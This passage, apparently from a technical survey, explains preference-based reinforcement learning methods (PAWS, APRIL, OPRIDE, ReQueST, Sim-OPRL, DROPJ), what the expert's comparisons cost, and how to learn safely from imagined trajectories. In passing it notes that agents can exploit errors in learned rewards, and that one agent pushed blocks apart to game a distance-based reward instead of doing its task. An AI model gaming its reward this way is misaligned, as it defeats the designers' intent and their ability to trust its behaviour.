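Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, keep a separate model but never ask it about single steps. They train an advantage function on comparisons of segments, with the same kind of loss as before. Most methods would then use its value for each step, although the comparisons constrain only the totals. PAWS uses the total $A(\tau)$ to give each recorded segment a weight:

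$$w(\tau) = \exp\bigl(A(\tau)/\lambda\bigr)$$

The policy then learns to imitate all the recorded segments, in proportion to their weights. If the numbers in rows A to D were advantages, every row would lead to the same update, because the two segments' totals differ by 2 in every row. With $\lambda = 1$, the preferred segment counts about 7.4 times as much as the other. A very large $\lambda$ would make the policy imitate all segments equally, and a very small one would leave it only a few segments to learn from. The program therefore picks $\lambda$ so that a chosen share of the segments (10% in the robot-arm tasks) has a real influence.

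The researchers tested PAWS on ten robot-arm tasks, using recordings from four policies that ranged from poor to very good. The best policy also served as the simulated expert. These are the average success rates, in per cent, with ranges where the researchers tried two network designs:

| Method | 50 preferences | 500 preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 46 | 57 |
| CPL | 43 | 68 |
| P-IQL | 49 | 71 |
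| Preference Transformer, which learns a reward model | 50 | 74 |
| PAWS, but with updates on single steps | 40–44 | 63–67 |
| PAWS | 51–52 | 78 |

The last two rows differ only in how the policy uses the advantage function, so they are the clearest evidence that dividing the credit hurts performance. When Taranovic and colleagues kept the same advantage function but shortened the update segments from 64 steps to 8, the success rate fell from 78% to 64%. With only 50 preferences, though, PAWS was barely better than the Preference Transformer. On four walking and running tasks, the better version of PAWS had the highest average return with both 50 and 500 preferences.

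Ten people also compared 50 pairs of recordings for each of two robot-arm tasks. Policies trained with PAWS on their answers opened a door 82–86% of the time, compared with 77% for the Preference Transformer and 74% for plain imitation. The button-pressing results for PAWS and the Preference Transformer were too close to tell which was better.

PAWS gives every step in a segment the same weight, so it doesn't have to divide the credit among them. This suits recordings in which each segment comes from a consistently good or bad policy, like those in the experiments. Taranovic and colleagues expect separate weights for each step to work better when a segment mixes good and bad actions. A seriously harmful action can easily occur in an otherwise good segment. If a robot drives well for 63 steps and bumps into someone on the 64th, the policy learns to imitate the bump as much as the good driving.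 A strong preference against the whole segment would prevent this, but then the policy would learn little from the good driving either.

### Inspecting, reusing and constraining what the agent learned

A designer can check a separate reward model for mistakes before training a policy, for example by testing whether it gives low rewards to recordings of collisions and near misses. CPL doesn't allow this independent check, because it scores an action only by how likely the policy is to choose it.

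Reward models are difficult to inspect in practice. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, used tools that highlight which parts of an input affect the reward. They found that learned rewards often relied on incidental features of the environment, and that the tools often highlighted irrelevant changes. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, converted rewards into simpler, equivalent ones before plotting them, which often made them much easier to understand. The method in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) learns the reward as a tree that people can read. But a readable reward can still mislead. A designer who saw row D would conclude that the expert dislikes passing behind people, when the −3 only reflects an arbitrary division of the credit.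 It is safer to check totals over whole segments.

A reward model can also remain useful after the policy is out of date. If the robot gets better brakes, hitting someone is still just as bad, so the designer can train a new policy on the old reward. CPL's policy and PAWS's advantage function are harder to reuse because they depend on what the robot can do next. Braking ten metres from a pedestrian may be the best action with the old brakes but needlessly early with the new ones. A reward model can have the same weakness if people judge by regret, because it then learns something close to an advantage, as *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* explains.

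Constraints are also easier to add to a learned reward. The designer can train a policy to maximise that reward while limiting the expected harm from collisions. The losses of CPL and PAWS contain no such limit. Both methods keep the policy close to recorded behaviour, which protects people only if that behaviour is safe. The designer could delete every segment that contains a collision, but the policy might still reach situations that the recordings don't cover. With any of these methods, she could add a separate filter that blocks dangerous actions while the robot is running.

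Learning from recordings means nobody gets hurt during training. Methods with a reward model can learn from recordings too, as P-IQL does. Christiano and colleagues instead had their agents practise on each Atari game for 50 million steps, which would be unacceptable for a robot among people. That much practice also gives an agent many chances to find and exploit errors in the learned reward.

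## What the comparisons cost the expert

Recordings let an agent learn without endangering anyone, but an expert still has to compare them, and people who can judge a course of chemotherapy usually have other work to do. The number of queries is only part of what this costs her. A fuller measure is

$$T = n\,(t_{\text{watch}} + t_{\text{decide}}) + t_{\text{wait}}$$

where $n$ is the number of queries and $t_{\text{wait}}$ is the total time she spends waiting for the next one. Mistakes increase $n$, because the learner needs further answers to correct them. Fatigue makes her slower and more likely to err.

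Christiano and colleagues made their 900 backflip comparisons in under an hour, so each took less than four seconds on average. Comparing whole runs takes longer. If the robot crosses the room in nine seconds on one run and fourteen on another, the expert needs 23 seconds just to watch them, and 900 such comparisons would take almost six hours. In *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag halve the viewing time by comparing each new run with the best one so far, which the expert has already seen but must remember correctly. In their tests on a real robot, she also had to put the robot back in its starting position after every run.

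An expert can spend longer waiting for the next query than answering it. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, tested an established method whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of answers. On a problem with only two variables, it got through 850 queries in ten hours, or one every 42 seconds. Their own method avoids most of this computation by estimating uncertainty only for the last layer of the reward model. The expert in these tests was a program, but a person would have spent most of those ten hours waiting.

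### How much one answer can settle

Each comparison gives at most one bit of information. Ten comparisons have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible outcomes, so they can single out one policy from at most 1,024. Finding the best of 1,000 policies therefore takes at least 10 comparisons. Ranking all 1,000 takes at least 8,530, because there are $1000!$ possible orders and $\log_2(1000!)$ is about 8,529.4. Learning only a good policy is therefore far easier than reproducing the expert's whole ranking.

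Ten is a lower limit, though, and the learner can reach it only if the policies are related in a way it can use. Suppose they differ only in how much distance the robot keeps from people, and the expert always prefers the policy closer to her ideal distance. Each answer then shows whether her ideal is above or below the midpoint between the two distances compared, and ten answers are enough. If the policies have nothing in common, every policy except the best has to lose at least once, which takes 999 comparisons. Most of the difference in how many comparisons methods need comes from what the learner can infer about policies the expert has never seen.

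Mistakes by the expert raise the minimum number of answers needed. If the expert picks the wrong option at random 10% of the time, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits of information, and reliably finding the best of 1,000 policies takes at least about 19 answers. At an error rate of 25%, it takes at least about 53.

### Choosing the next comparison

In active query selection, the learner picks the comparison whose answer should help it most. *APRIL*, the 2012 successor to PPL, does this by tracking every set of weights that fits the expert's answers so far. PPL used only the smallest such weights, so it scored unfamiliar situations zero and needed a separate bonus for diversity.

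Any candidate run divides the remaining weights into two groups: those under which it beats the best run so far, and those under which it doesn't. The expert's answer eliminates one group. An even division eliminates the most, but Akrour and colleagues want a good policy rather than an accurate model of the expert, so they use a different criterion, the expected utility of selection:

$$\text{EUS}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\bigl[\max\bigl(J_w(\tau),\, J_w(\tau^{\text{best}})\bigr)\bigr]$$

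Here $J_w$ is the score under weights $w$, and the average runs over all the weights that still fit. It is the score the program can expect from whichever run the expert prefers. In an invented example, four sets of weights remain, all equally likely, and the best run so far scores 5 under each:

| Candidate | Scores under the four sets | Average score | Expected utility of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
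| A | 5.5, 5.5, 5.5, 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| B | 9, 8, 2, 1 | 5 | 6.75 |
| C | 6, 6, 4, 4 | 5 | 5.5 |
| D | 9, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 6 |

A is sure to be an improvement, but the program can already predict the expert's answer. C divides the weights as evenly as B, but little depends on the result. B is the best choice because it may be much better than the current best, and if it isn't, the program can go back to the run that scores 5.

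For the same reason, the criterion ignores how bad a rejected run is, which is harmless in a simulation but not on a physical robot. If B's two low scores were both −100 instead of 2 and 1, its expected utility of selection would still be 6.75.

With hundreds of weights, the program can't average over every set that fits. Akrour and colleagues therefore represent each group by a single set of weights. They solve PPL's optimisation problem twice, once with the extra condition that the candidate wins, which gives $w^+$, and once with the condition that it loses, which gives $w^-$. To estimate how likely each group is, they use the inverse of $F$, the quantity that PPL minimises. A high $F$ means that the program needs large, contrived weights to fit the answers, so that group is probably small. The approximate criterion is

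$$\frac{J_{w^+}(\tau)}{F(w^+)} + \frac{J_{w^-}(\tau^{\text{best}})}{F(w^-)}$$

averaged over several runs of the candidate policy.

In the river with six states, where the expert has seen policies that reach states 2, 4 and 5, the policy that reaches state 6 scores $3/1.25 + 2/1.25 = 4$. The policy that never leaves the start scores $0/5.25 + 2/0.75$, or about 2.7, because only very odd weights would make it the best. The policy that stops at state 3 scores 3.1. So the program tries state 6 next, and would do so even if state 6 were a waterfall. It doesn't use the diversity setting $\alpha$, which could lead PPL to pick the start.

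Akrour and colleagues tested the approximation on an artificial problem with 1,000 options and between 10 and 100 weights. It performed about as well as an estimate based on 10,000 sampled sets of weights. As the number of weights grew, however, choosing options at random worked just as well. PPL's descriptions of robot behaviour could have several hundred weights, so a reduction in comparisons on small problems may not carry over to real robots.

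### Fifteen comparisons against one demonstration

Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on two simulated tasks. In the mountain-car problem, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. The other was a version of the chemotherapy problem with twelve monthly doses, each between 0 and 1, and random variation in how patients respond. They compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which started from an expert's demonstration.

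Inverse reinforcement learning found an optimal policy in its second round on the chemotherapy task and after seven rounds on average on the car task. APRIL matched that result after about 15 comparisons on both tasks, while a general-purpose optimiser did not match it in the time allowed. These figures are averages over 101 runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

Fifteen comparisons were thus as useful as one excellent demonstration. An expert who can demonstrate the task should probably do that instead, but APRIL is meant for experts who can't. Akrour and colleagues didn't run PPL on the same tasks, so the tests don't show how many comparisons the new criterion saves.

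Fixed rules, rather than an expert, made the comparisons. On the chemotherapy task, the rule preferred whichever course of treatment ended with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity. It gave the two equal weight, although doctors find that trade-off hard to settle, and it ignored deaths. A doctor who had to consider both the trade-off and deaths might need more than 15 comparisons, or might be unable to rank some of the pairs.

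### Doubt about the reward and doubt about the best policy

Many later methods choose the pair of segments on which several reward models disagree most. This can waste the expert's time on questions whose answers don't affect what the agent should do. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four actions. Two end the run immediately, with rewards that could be anywhere between −1 and 1. The other two earn nothing at first but lead to situations with a high return. The reward models disagree most about the first two, so the learner asks the expert to compare those. Her answer improves the reward model but is irrelevant to the best policy, which never chooses either action.

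OPRIDE works from recordings. After each answer it trains two reward models and uses each to estimate the long-term value $V$ of the recorded segments. It then looks for the pair that maximises

$$\bigl|\,(V_1(\tau) - V_2(\tau)) - (V_1(\tau') - V_2(\tau'))\,\bigr|$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the two estimates. If the first model values the segments at 8 and 5 and the second at 4 and 7, the result is 6, and the expert's answer will show which model has the order right. If the second model values them at 4 and 1, the result is 0. The models then disagree about how good both segments are but agree that the first is better by 3, so there is little point in asking.

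Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing ten queries on seven tasks for a simulated robot arm, keeping the rest of the method the same. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, random queries averaged 58, queries chosen by disagreement about rewards averaged 57, and queries chosen by disagreement about values averaged 83. Christiano and colleagues had also found that choosing queries by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks, as Cercola and colleagues point out.

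The recordings may explain part of the gap. Only 50 of the 1,000 recorded runs came from a policy aimed at the task throughout, and the rest consisted mostly of random actions. About 90% of randomly chosen pairs would include none of those 50. Choosing pairs carefully matters less when most of the recordings are worth comparing.

Ignoring bad outcomes is also riskier than the four-action example suggests. Suppose the two actions that end the run are hitting a wall and hitting a person. Which is worse matters when the robot can't avoid both, for example because its brakes fail. Such emergencies affect a value estimate only in proportion to how often they occur in the recordings, so a learner that can make only a few queries may never include them. The designer could reserve some queries for rare but serious situations, but the robot would then learn the everyday task more slowly.

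### What the theory guarantees

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved what they believe was the first regret guarantee for learning from preferences. Regret here means the total return the agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. (The regret discussed earlier, by which people judge behaviour, concerns single segments.) Their algorithm keeps one probability distribution over how the environment works and another over the reward at each step. In every round it samples two pairs, each with one environment model and one reward function, then computes the best policy for each pair and runs both policies. The expert then says which run was better. When the distributions are wide, the two policies tend to differ and the agent explores. As the expert's answers narrow the distributions, both policies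 approach the best one.

With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps of practice, the regret eventually grows no faster than

$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A}$$

Four times as much practice doubles the total loss, so the average loss per step halves. The guarantee requires finite numbers of states and actions, a hidden reward that adds up over a run, and an expert whose chance of choosing the better run rises linearly with the difference in returns. It holds only in the long run, so a designer can't use it to work out how many comparisons to plan for.

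Regret is a useful measure when practice is expensive or dangerous, because it counts every poor run. If the agent practises in a simulator, only the final policy matters. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, limit the shortfall of that policy instead. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their limit after $K$ comparisons is

$$\sqrt{\frac{S^2 A H^3}{K}}$$

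where $H$ is the length of a run. For a problem with six states, two actions and runs of 20 steps, the limit falls to 1, out of a highest possible return of 20, after about 576,000 comparisons. Simulated experiments need far fewer, so the formula is a poor guide to actual costs. It is more useful for showing what makes learning expensive. Twice as many states require four times as many comparisons, and runs twice as long require eight times as many. Existing comparisons from a competent expert lower the limit considerably.

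Agnihotri and colleagues describe the expert's competence with two numbers. $\beta$ measures how reliably she follows her own view. At zero she answers at random, and at very high values she always picks the run she scores higher. $\lambda$ measures how close her view is to the true reward. In their simulations, greater competence of either kind reduced the final shortfall, and so did more data, even from a mediocre expert.

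More answers can average out an expert's random slips, but they can't correct a mistaken view. If a doctor underestimates how much a side effect troubles patients, a thousand more comparisons from her will only reproduce that view more precisely. The learner would need answers from someone else, such as the patients.

### Ten comparisons or ten thousand

With ten queries per task, OPRIDE averaged 65 across ten robot-arm tasks, compared with 57 for the best competing method. On a hammering task, it scored 50 after ten queries, 76 after 20, and 79 after 30. Another 70 queries added less than a point.

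*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used tasks from the same collection but allowed between 500 and 10,000 comparisons per task, with the most for the hammer task. Its agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan, favouring plans that look rewarding or whose results are uncertain. To choose queries, it adds together how likely one segment is to win and how much the reward models disagree about that. Averaged over all ten tasks and the whole of training, the agent succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 63% without these bonuses for uncertainty and 69% when only the query selection was changed to the ordinary method. On the hammer task, it averaged only 30%.

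OPRIDE thus used a thousandth as many comparisons on the hammer task, but its agent started with 1,000 recordings, 50 of them from a slightly disturbed version of a working solution. UBP2's agent started with nothing. The scores also measure different things, since one is the return of the finished policy and the other a success rate that includes the early stages of training. A low query count often means that somebody has supplied the missing information in another form:

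| Source and task | Comparisons | Who answered | What the learner was given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues, car and chemotherapy | About 15 | A fixed rule | A simulator in which to try policies |
| Akrour and colleagues, real robot | About 5 | The researchers | 16 hand-made states and a model of how actions change them |
| Yang and colleagues, robot arm | 10 | A program | 1,000 recordings, some of them good |
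| Yang and colleagues, Atari | 50 from each of 15 people per game | People with gaming experience | Recordings |
| Nabail and colleagues, robot arm | 500 to 10,000 | The hidden reward | Nothing beforehand |
| Cercola and colleagues, test function with ten variables | Up to 4,000 | A program | Nothing beforehand |

In the Atari experiment, the largest of these with people, fifteen evaluators each made 50 comparisons for each of five games, or 750 per game. OPRIDE scored highest in all five, with 257 in Breakout, for instance, against 154 for the next best method. This is good evidence that its way of choosing queries also works with human answers, but not that ten human answers are enough, since each game used 75 times as many. Yang and colleagues don't report how long the evaluators took or how often they contradicted one another, so it's unclear how demanding those 750 comparisons were.

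### Mistakes, indifference and fatigue

APRIL assumes an expert who never errs. Akrour and colleagues found that this assumption hardly holds on a real robot, and in 2013 they published a version that allows for mistakes. It assumes that the expert always answers correctly when the scores of two runs differ by more than a threshold, and that the smaller the difference below this threshold, the closer she comes to guessing. The threshold can change from one answer to the next, and the program averages over all its possible values up to a maximum $M$. If the better run scores $z$ points more, the chance that she prefers it is then

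$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{2M}\left(1 + \ln\frac{M}{z}\right)$$

for differences up to $M$. With $M = 0.5$, the value in the robot tests, she is right 67% of the time when the difference is 0.05 and 92% of the time when it is 0.25. For differences above 0.5 the model rules out mistakes altogether. That is a risky assumption, because one careless answer about a very obvious difference would permanently eliminate the correct weights. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by assuming that some answers are random however large the difference.

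In the tests, a small wheeled robot with a camera had to drive up to another robot that had its lights on. After each run, one of the researchers touched the front sensors for "better" or the back sensors for "worse". In all five trials, the robot reached its target after five answers. In one trial, the third answer mistakenly favoured a run with less time at the target. The program then gave its highest weight to having nothing in sight, and the robot went off course but recovered after the next answer. This single recovery on an easy task shows that the method can cope with an error, but not how many errors it can tolerate.

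In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag describe a variant in which the expert can touch the side sensors to answer that a run is neither better nor worse. They added this third answer because early runs were often equally useless. The program records it as two preferences, one in each direction, which favours weights that give both runs the same score. This is right if the expert is indifferent, but if she finds the runs impossible to compare, the program learns an equality she never meant. On a simulated grid with 25 positions, only 75% of the variant's trials had succeeded after 60 answers, which Akrour and colleagues attribute mainly to a poor approximation in their calculations.

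Forcing the expert to choose between nearly equal runs wastes most of her effort. Under the Bradley-Terry model with a temperature of 1, she picks the better run 52.5% of the time if the returns differ by 0.1. Each answer then provides about 0.002 bits, so she would need to give more than 500 answers to provide one bit. If the returns differ by 2, one answer provides almost half a bit.

The learner's choice of queries therefore affects how often the expert errs. Akrour and colleagues paired two learners with equally competent experts in a simulated grid world, but set one learner to assume that its expert was much less competent. That learner gave each answer less weight, improved more slowly and kept showing its expert poor runs that were hard to tell apart, so she made more mistakes than the other expert. Assuming that an expert is less competent can therefore cause some of the errors that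 the assumption is meant to guard against. Slightly unreliable answers helped, however, in RiverSwim, a test problem where a small reward near the start distracts from a larger one far away. Most versions of Novoseller and colleagues' algorithm did best with such answers there, because an occasional mistake kept the agent from settling for the small reward.

Fatigue is harder to assess because none of these experiments measured it, but its effect could be large. If an expert's error rate rises from 5% to 20% during a long session, the most information an answer can provide drops from 0.71 to 0.28 bits, so her late answers are about 40% as informative as her early ones. A threshold that varies between answers allows for such a change but can't detect it. A designer could detect it by repeating a few early queries at the end of the session, which gives the expert more work, or could keep sessions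 short instead.

### Using someone else's judgement

Another way to save the expert's time is to use existing judgements. In 2026, researchers working on sepsis treatment drew preferences from clinical notes, which doctors write anyway. The notes may cover far more patients than any doctor could compare for a study, and they record how real patients fared. However, doctors tend to treat the sickest patients most aggressively, so notes on aggressive treatment may read worse even when it was the right choice. The notes also cover only the treatments doctors chose, and doctors did not write them to compare two courses of treatment.

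A language or vision model could also answer the queries. A machine judge is cheap and doesn't tire, but its usefulness depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. Suppose it agrees with the expert 80% of the time. If its errors are random, a majority vote over 15 answers to the same query will be right more than 99% of the time. If it always misjudges the same fifth of cases, asking again doesn't help. For example, a vision model that judges the scratching robot from video would have as much trouble as a person seeing how hard the robot presses.

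The expert has to check such a judge before anyone relies on it. Estimating an agreement rate of around 80% to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 of her own comparisons. If collisions are rare, that sample would contain few of them, so she would have to check collisions separately. Checking the judge can still save her time if it then answers 10,000 queries, but if a method needs only 15, it would be quicker to ask her directly.

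### When the expert is a program that knows the reward

The most serious objection to these query counts is that most come from simulated experts. A simulated expert answers using a reward or ranking rule that someone has already written, and comparisons were supposed to make writing one unnecessary. Researchers therefore test mostly on tasks whose objective is easy to state. Comparisons may also be unusually easy to learn from in these tasks, because the hidden reward is usually a sum of per-step rewards, as the learner assumes.

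Simulated experts can also detect what a person would miss, such as a tiny difference in return between two half-second clips. Human answers were at least half as useful as simulated ones on most of Christiano and colleagues' benchmark tasks, but the people giving them had detailed instructions, and the ratio may not hold for experts without them.

Published counts also leave out the work of tuning. Nabail and colleagues chose how far ahead their agent plans separately for each task. On a task of sweeping an object into a hole, the average success rate was 36% when the agent planned 7 steps ahead and 15% when it planned 11. To compare the two, they had to train the agent both ways, with up to 5,000 comparisons each time, and measure how often each version succeeded. Yang and colleagues tried six values for one of OPRIDE's settings and five for another, and some of these lowered the score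 on one task from 93 to about 71. With a simulated expert, such trials take only computing time. A human expert would have to answer again whenever a new setting led to different queries, and would also have to judge the finished policies.

Simulated experts are still useful because they let researchers compare two ways of choosing queries under identical conditions and repeat the test thousands of times with little effort. But the comparison counts are best read as optimistic estimates of how many a person would have to provide.

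The expert has to make even more comparisons when harms are rare. If 1% of recorded runs contain a collision, 50 random comparisons of whole runs have a 37% chance of including none. In that case, even perfect answers from the expert would not reveal how she judges collisions. Deliberately choosing runs with collisions solves this, but only if the designer knows which harms to look for and has recordings of them.

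Whether an expert has time for the comparisons depends heavily on the task. Comparing a few hundred short clips of a robot takes less than an hour, which is not long to spend on teaching a behaviour nobody can specify. A doctor who needs two minutes to compare two courses of chemotherapy could answer 15 queries in half an hour. Making as many comparisons as the Atari evaluators made for each game would take her 25 hours, and making 10,000 would take more than eight working weeks.

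## Letting the expert judge dangerous behaviour without carrying it out

The expert needs to see crashes or near misses, and ordinary methods get them by letting the agent crash. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained a standard agent to collect apples in a simulated arena without walls. Even in the best case, it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to.

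A common remedy is to learn a simulator from recordings, ask the expert to judge simulated runs, and only then let the agent act in the real world. This way the agent harms nobody while it learns, which is half of what the fifth premise requires. But someone has to make the recordings, and the expert can judge only the dangers that the simulator can reproduce.

### Trajectories that never happened

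A learned simulator of this kind is a world model. Researchers train it on recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action:

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \hat f(\hat s_t, a_t)$$

Feeding each prediction back into the model as the new starting point produces an imagined trajectory for any sequence of actions, including ones too dangerous to try. If the recordings show how the wheeled robot moves when it drives forwards, the model can predict that another second of driving will take it into the person ahead. The expert watches a video of this imagined collision and compares it with an imagined run in which the robot stops. Her answers train the reward model, so the recordings don't need to contain any rewards.

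When the agent acts, it usually uses model predictive control. It simulates several short action sequences in the world model and adds up the predicted rewards of each. It then carries out the first few actions of the best sequence and plans again.

Prediction errors build up over time, which is one reason to show the expert short clips. If each predicted step has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, a 20-step clip has no such error 82% of the time, a 50-step clip 61% of the time, and a 1,000-step run almost never.

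### ReQueST

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed an early version of this approach called ReQueST. The program searches for four kinds of imagined trajectory to show the expert:

- those on which several reward models disagree;
- those with the highest predicted reward, in case the reward model is wrong about them;
- those with the lowest predicted reward, which are likely to include dangerous behaviour;
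- those that differ most from everything the expert has already judged.

The expert labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Reddy and colleagues note that she could compare trajectories instead.

In one test, the agent trained in one corner of a map, near its goal, and later started from the opposite corner, near a trap. With methods that showed the expert only real runs, the agent never came across the trap during training and later got caught in it 75% of the time. ReQueST's agent learned to recognise the trap and never entered it. The test suited ReQueST because the expert could be shown any position on the map, including those the agent could not reach, and the expert was simulated.

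The world model in these experiments came from random exploration, which Reddy and colleagues admit may itself lead to unsafe states. They argue that one world model can serve many tasks, so the harm occurs only once. Even a single harm is serious if it is an injury, so they also suggest using recordings of careful experts and of past failures.

Rahtz and colleagues tried the method with people and a more realistic 3D arena. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena while trying not to fall off. Contractors spent another ten hours rating imagined clips, drawing a curve for each clip to show how well the agent was doing at each moment.

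The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. The standard agent ate all three, but training it caused between 3 and 20 times as many falls, depending on the size of the arena. With ReQueST, the only falls during training were contractors' mistakes while recording. The standard agent lost only 1 point per fall, as much as it gained per apple. When Rahtz and colleagues raised the penalty to 5 or 10, the agent failed to learn the task. The same difficulty leads designers of driving rewards to choose lenient penalties.

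In another version of the arena, touching either of two blocks was unsafe, and the distance between them set the standard agent's reward. That agent pushed the blocks apart and hardly ever did the task. ReQueST's agent could do the task because its reward came from the contractors' judgements, although it still touched the blocks fairly often when the arena was small.

### Comparing imagined runs

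In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) replaced labels with pairwise comparisons. Their method, MoP-RL, plans by simulating many action sequences and repeatedly refining the best ones. The sequences usually start out poor and improve, so planning already produces a varied set of simulated runs for the expert to compare.

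On a simplified itch-scratching task, MoP-RL reached a higher reward after 8 training runs than a method without a world model did after 100. Both used 80 comparisons from a simulated expert. But Liu and colleagues had first used 2,500 exploratory runs to train the world model, while the other method needed only 150. The agent in those 2,500 runs earned a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, much like the bonus that could send PPL's swimmer over a waterfall. MoP-RL therefore saves real runs only if many users share the same world model, and exploring to train that model is dangerous unless it happens somewhere harmless.

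### Cautious about the world, curious about the reward

Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed the exploration. Their algorithm, Sim-OPRL, starts from a fixed set of recordings and never acts in the real environment during training. It works like this:

1. Train five world models on different samples of the recordings. Where they disagree, the recordings don't show clearly what would happen.
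2. Train five reward models on the expert's answers so far. For each one, find the policy that earns the most in the average world model, minus a penalty wherever the world models disagree.
3. Simulate ten runs of each policy. From runs of different policies, choose the pair on which the reward models disagree most about the expert's answer.
4. Ask the expert which of the two runs is better, then return to step 2.

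If one reward model gives the first run a 90% chance of being preferred and another gives it 20%, their disagreement is 0.7. The program looks for the pair of runs with the largest disagreement.

The algorithm is thus optimistic about uncertain rewards and pessimistic about uncertain dynamics, because the expert can resolve only the uncertainty about rewards. Her answers show what she wants, but not what a drug would do to a patient whose condition never appears in the records, so asking about such a patient would waste a query. When Pace and colleagues removed the pessimism from the simulated runs in a small test problem, performance fell.

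Once the queries are used up, the program looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda_R\,u_R(s_t,a_t) - \lambda_T\,u_T(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]$$

where $\hat r$ is the average predicted reward, $u_R$ is the disagreement among the reward models and $u_T$ the disagreement among the world models. At this stage the program is pessimistic about rewards too, because the expert is no longer there to correct it.

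The two settings $\lambda_R$ and $\lambda_T$ determine how cautious the policy is. Suppose a familiar treatment has a predicted reward of 6, and the reward models and world models each disagree by 0.5. An unfamiliar treatment has a predicted reward of 8, but the reward models disagree by 1 and the world models by 4. With both settings at 1, the familiar treatment scores higher, at 5 against 3. With $\lambda_R = 0.1$ and $\lambda_T = 0.5$, the unfamiliar one scores higher, at 5.9 against 5.7. Pace and colleagues used both pairs of settings, on different problems, and say that the user has to choose them. Someone therefore still has to decide how heavily to penalise uncertainty, even though the expert no longer has to put a number on harm.

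### How many answers for a sepsis policy

The most realistic test was a simulation of patients with sepsis. At each step, the policy decided whether to give antibiotics, drugs to control blood pressure, and mechanical ventilation. The simulation had 1,440 possible patient states, and a nearly optimal policy with some noise generated the 10,000 recorded courses of treatment. The target was a policy within 20 points of the best possible on a 100-point scale.

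| Source of the runs to compare | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| Recorded patients, choosing the most uncertain pairs | 642 |
| Imagined patients (Sim-OPRL) | 225 |
| New patients, treated in order to learn | 75 |

These are averages over six repetitions, and the margins of error are far smaller than the gaps. The method in the last row requires trying out treatments on patients. Avoiding such experiments takes about 150 extra comparisons, which a hospital would surely accept. The numbers are less certain, because a program answered the queries using the hidden reward, which was 1 for survival and −1 for death. A doctor would also have to judge simulated patients from a list of their vital signs.

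A smaller test shows why imagined runs can be more informative than recorded ones. It had five states, one of them harmful, and every recorded run passed through the harmful state. Comparing recorded runs therefore revealed little about how bad that state was, and the program needed 30 comparisons. With imagined runs, the program could show the expert a route that avoided the harmful state, and it needed only four comparisons.

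Imagined runs are only as good as the world model, though. According to Pace and colleagues' analysis, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{(\epsilon - \epsilon_T)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the shortfall the designer will accept and $\epsilon_T$ is the shortfall that errors in the world model would cause even if the reward were known exactly. If the designer accepts a shortfall of 20 points and the world model accounts for 5, there are 15 left for errors in the reward. If it accounts for 15, only 5 are left, and the expert has to answer nine times as many queries. Once the world model uses up the whole allowance, the formula offers no guarantee, however many queries she answers.

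### Adding a reason to each preference

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, tested comparisons of imagined trajectories with human participants. In their method, DROPJ, a person produces the trajectories by driving inside the world model, so the computer doesn't have to search for them. They tested it on a top-down racing game where driving onto the grass or kerb counted as unsafe.

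The researchers first drove 600 episodes in the actual game, mostly safely but sometimes badly on purpose, and trained a world model on them. One of them then spent about five minutes driving ten episodes inside the world model, where they could leave the road freely. The program cut these episodes into clips of 20 steps and showed them in random pairs.

For each pair, the expert says whether each clip is safe. If exactly one is, the program records a preference for it. If neither is, it records a tie. Only if both are safe does the expert say which one she prefers. These safety judgements are the justifications, and they change the target that the reward model has to match:

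| Expert's judgement | Target probability for the better clip | Gap in return that fits exactly |
|---|---|---|
| One clip is safe, the other isn't | 1 | Unlimited |
| Both are safe, one is better | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| Both are unsafe, or equally good | 0.5 | 0 |

The last column follows from the Bradley-Terry formula, because $\ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.1$. A preference for faster driving stops pushing the rewards apart once the gap reaches 1.1, while a preference for staying on the road never stops. This provides some of the information about strength that an ordinary preference lacks, but it doesn't distinguish degrees of harm, so a clip in which the car touches the grass counts as just as bad as one in which it drives far onto the grass.

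Kazantzidis and colleagues prove that safety answers usually have more influence on training, and they present this as proof that reward models trained this way put safety first. The proof doesn't limit how often the finished policy will leave the road.

### What DROPJ achieved

The DROPJ agent took no unsafe steps in the actual game during training because it never acted there. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass before it drove well. It earned 10 points for each new patch of road and lost only 1 for leaving the road, so it had little incentive to be careful, and a stricter reward might have reduced the number. DROPJ's count of zero also excludes the researchers' own unsafe driving when they made the recordings.

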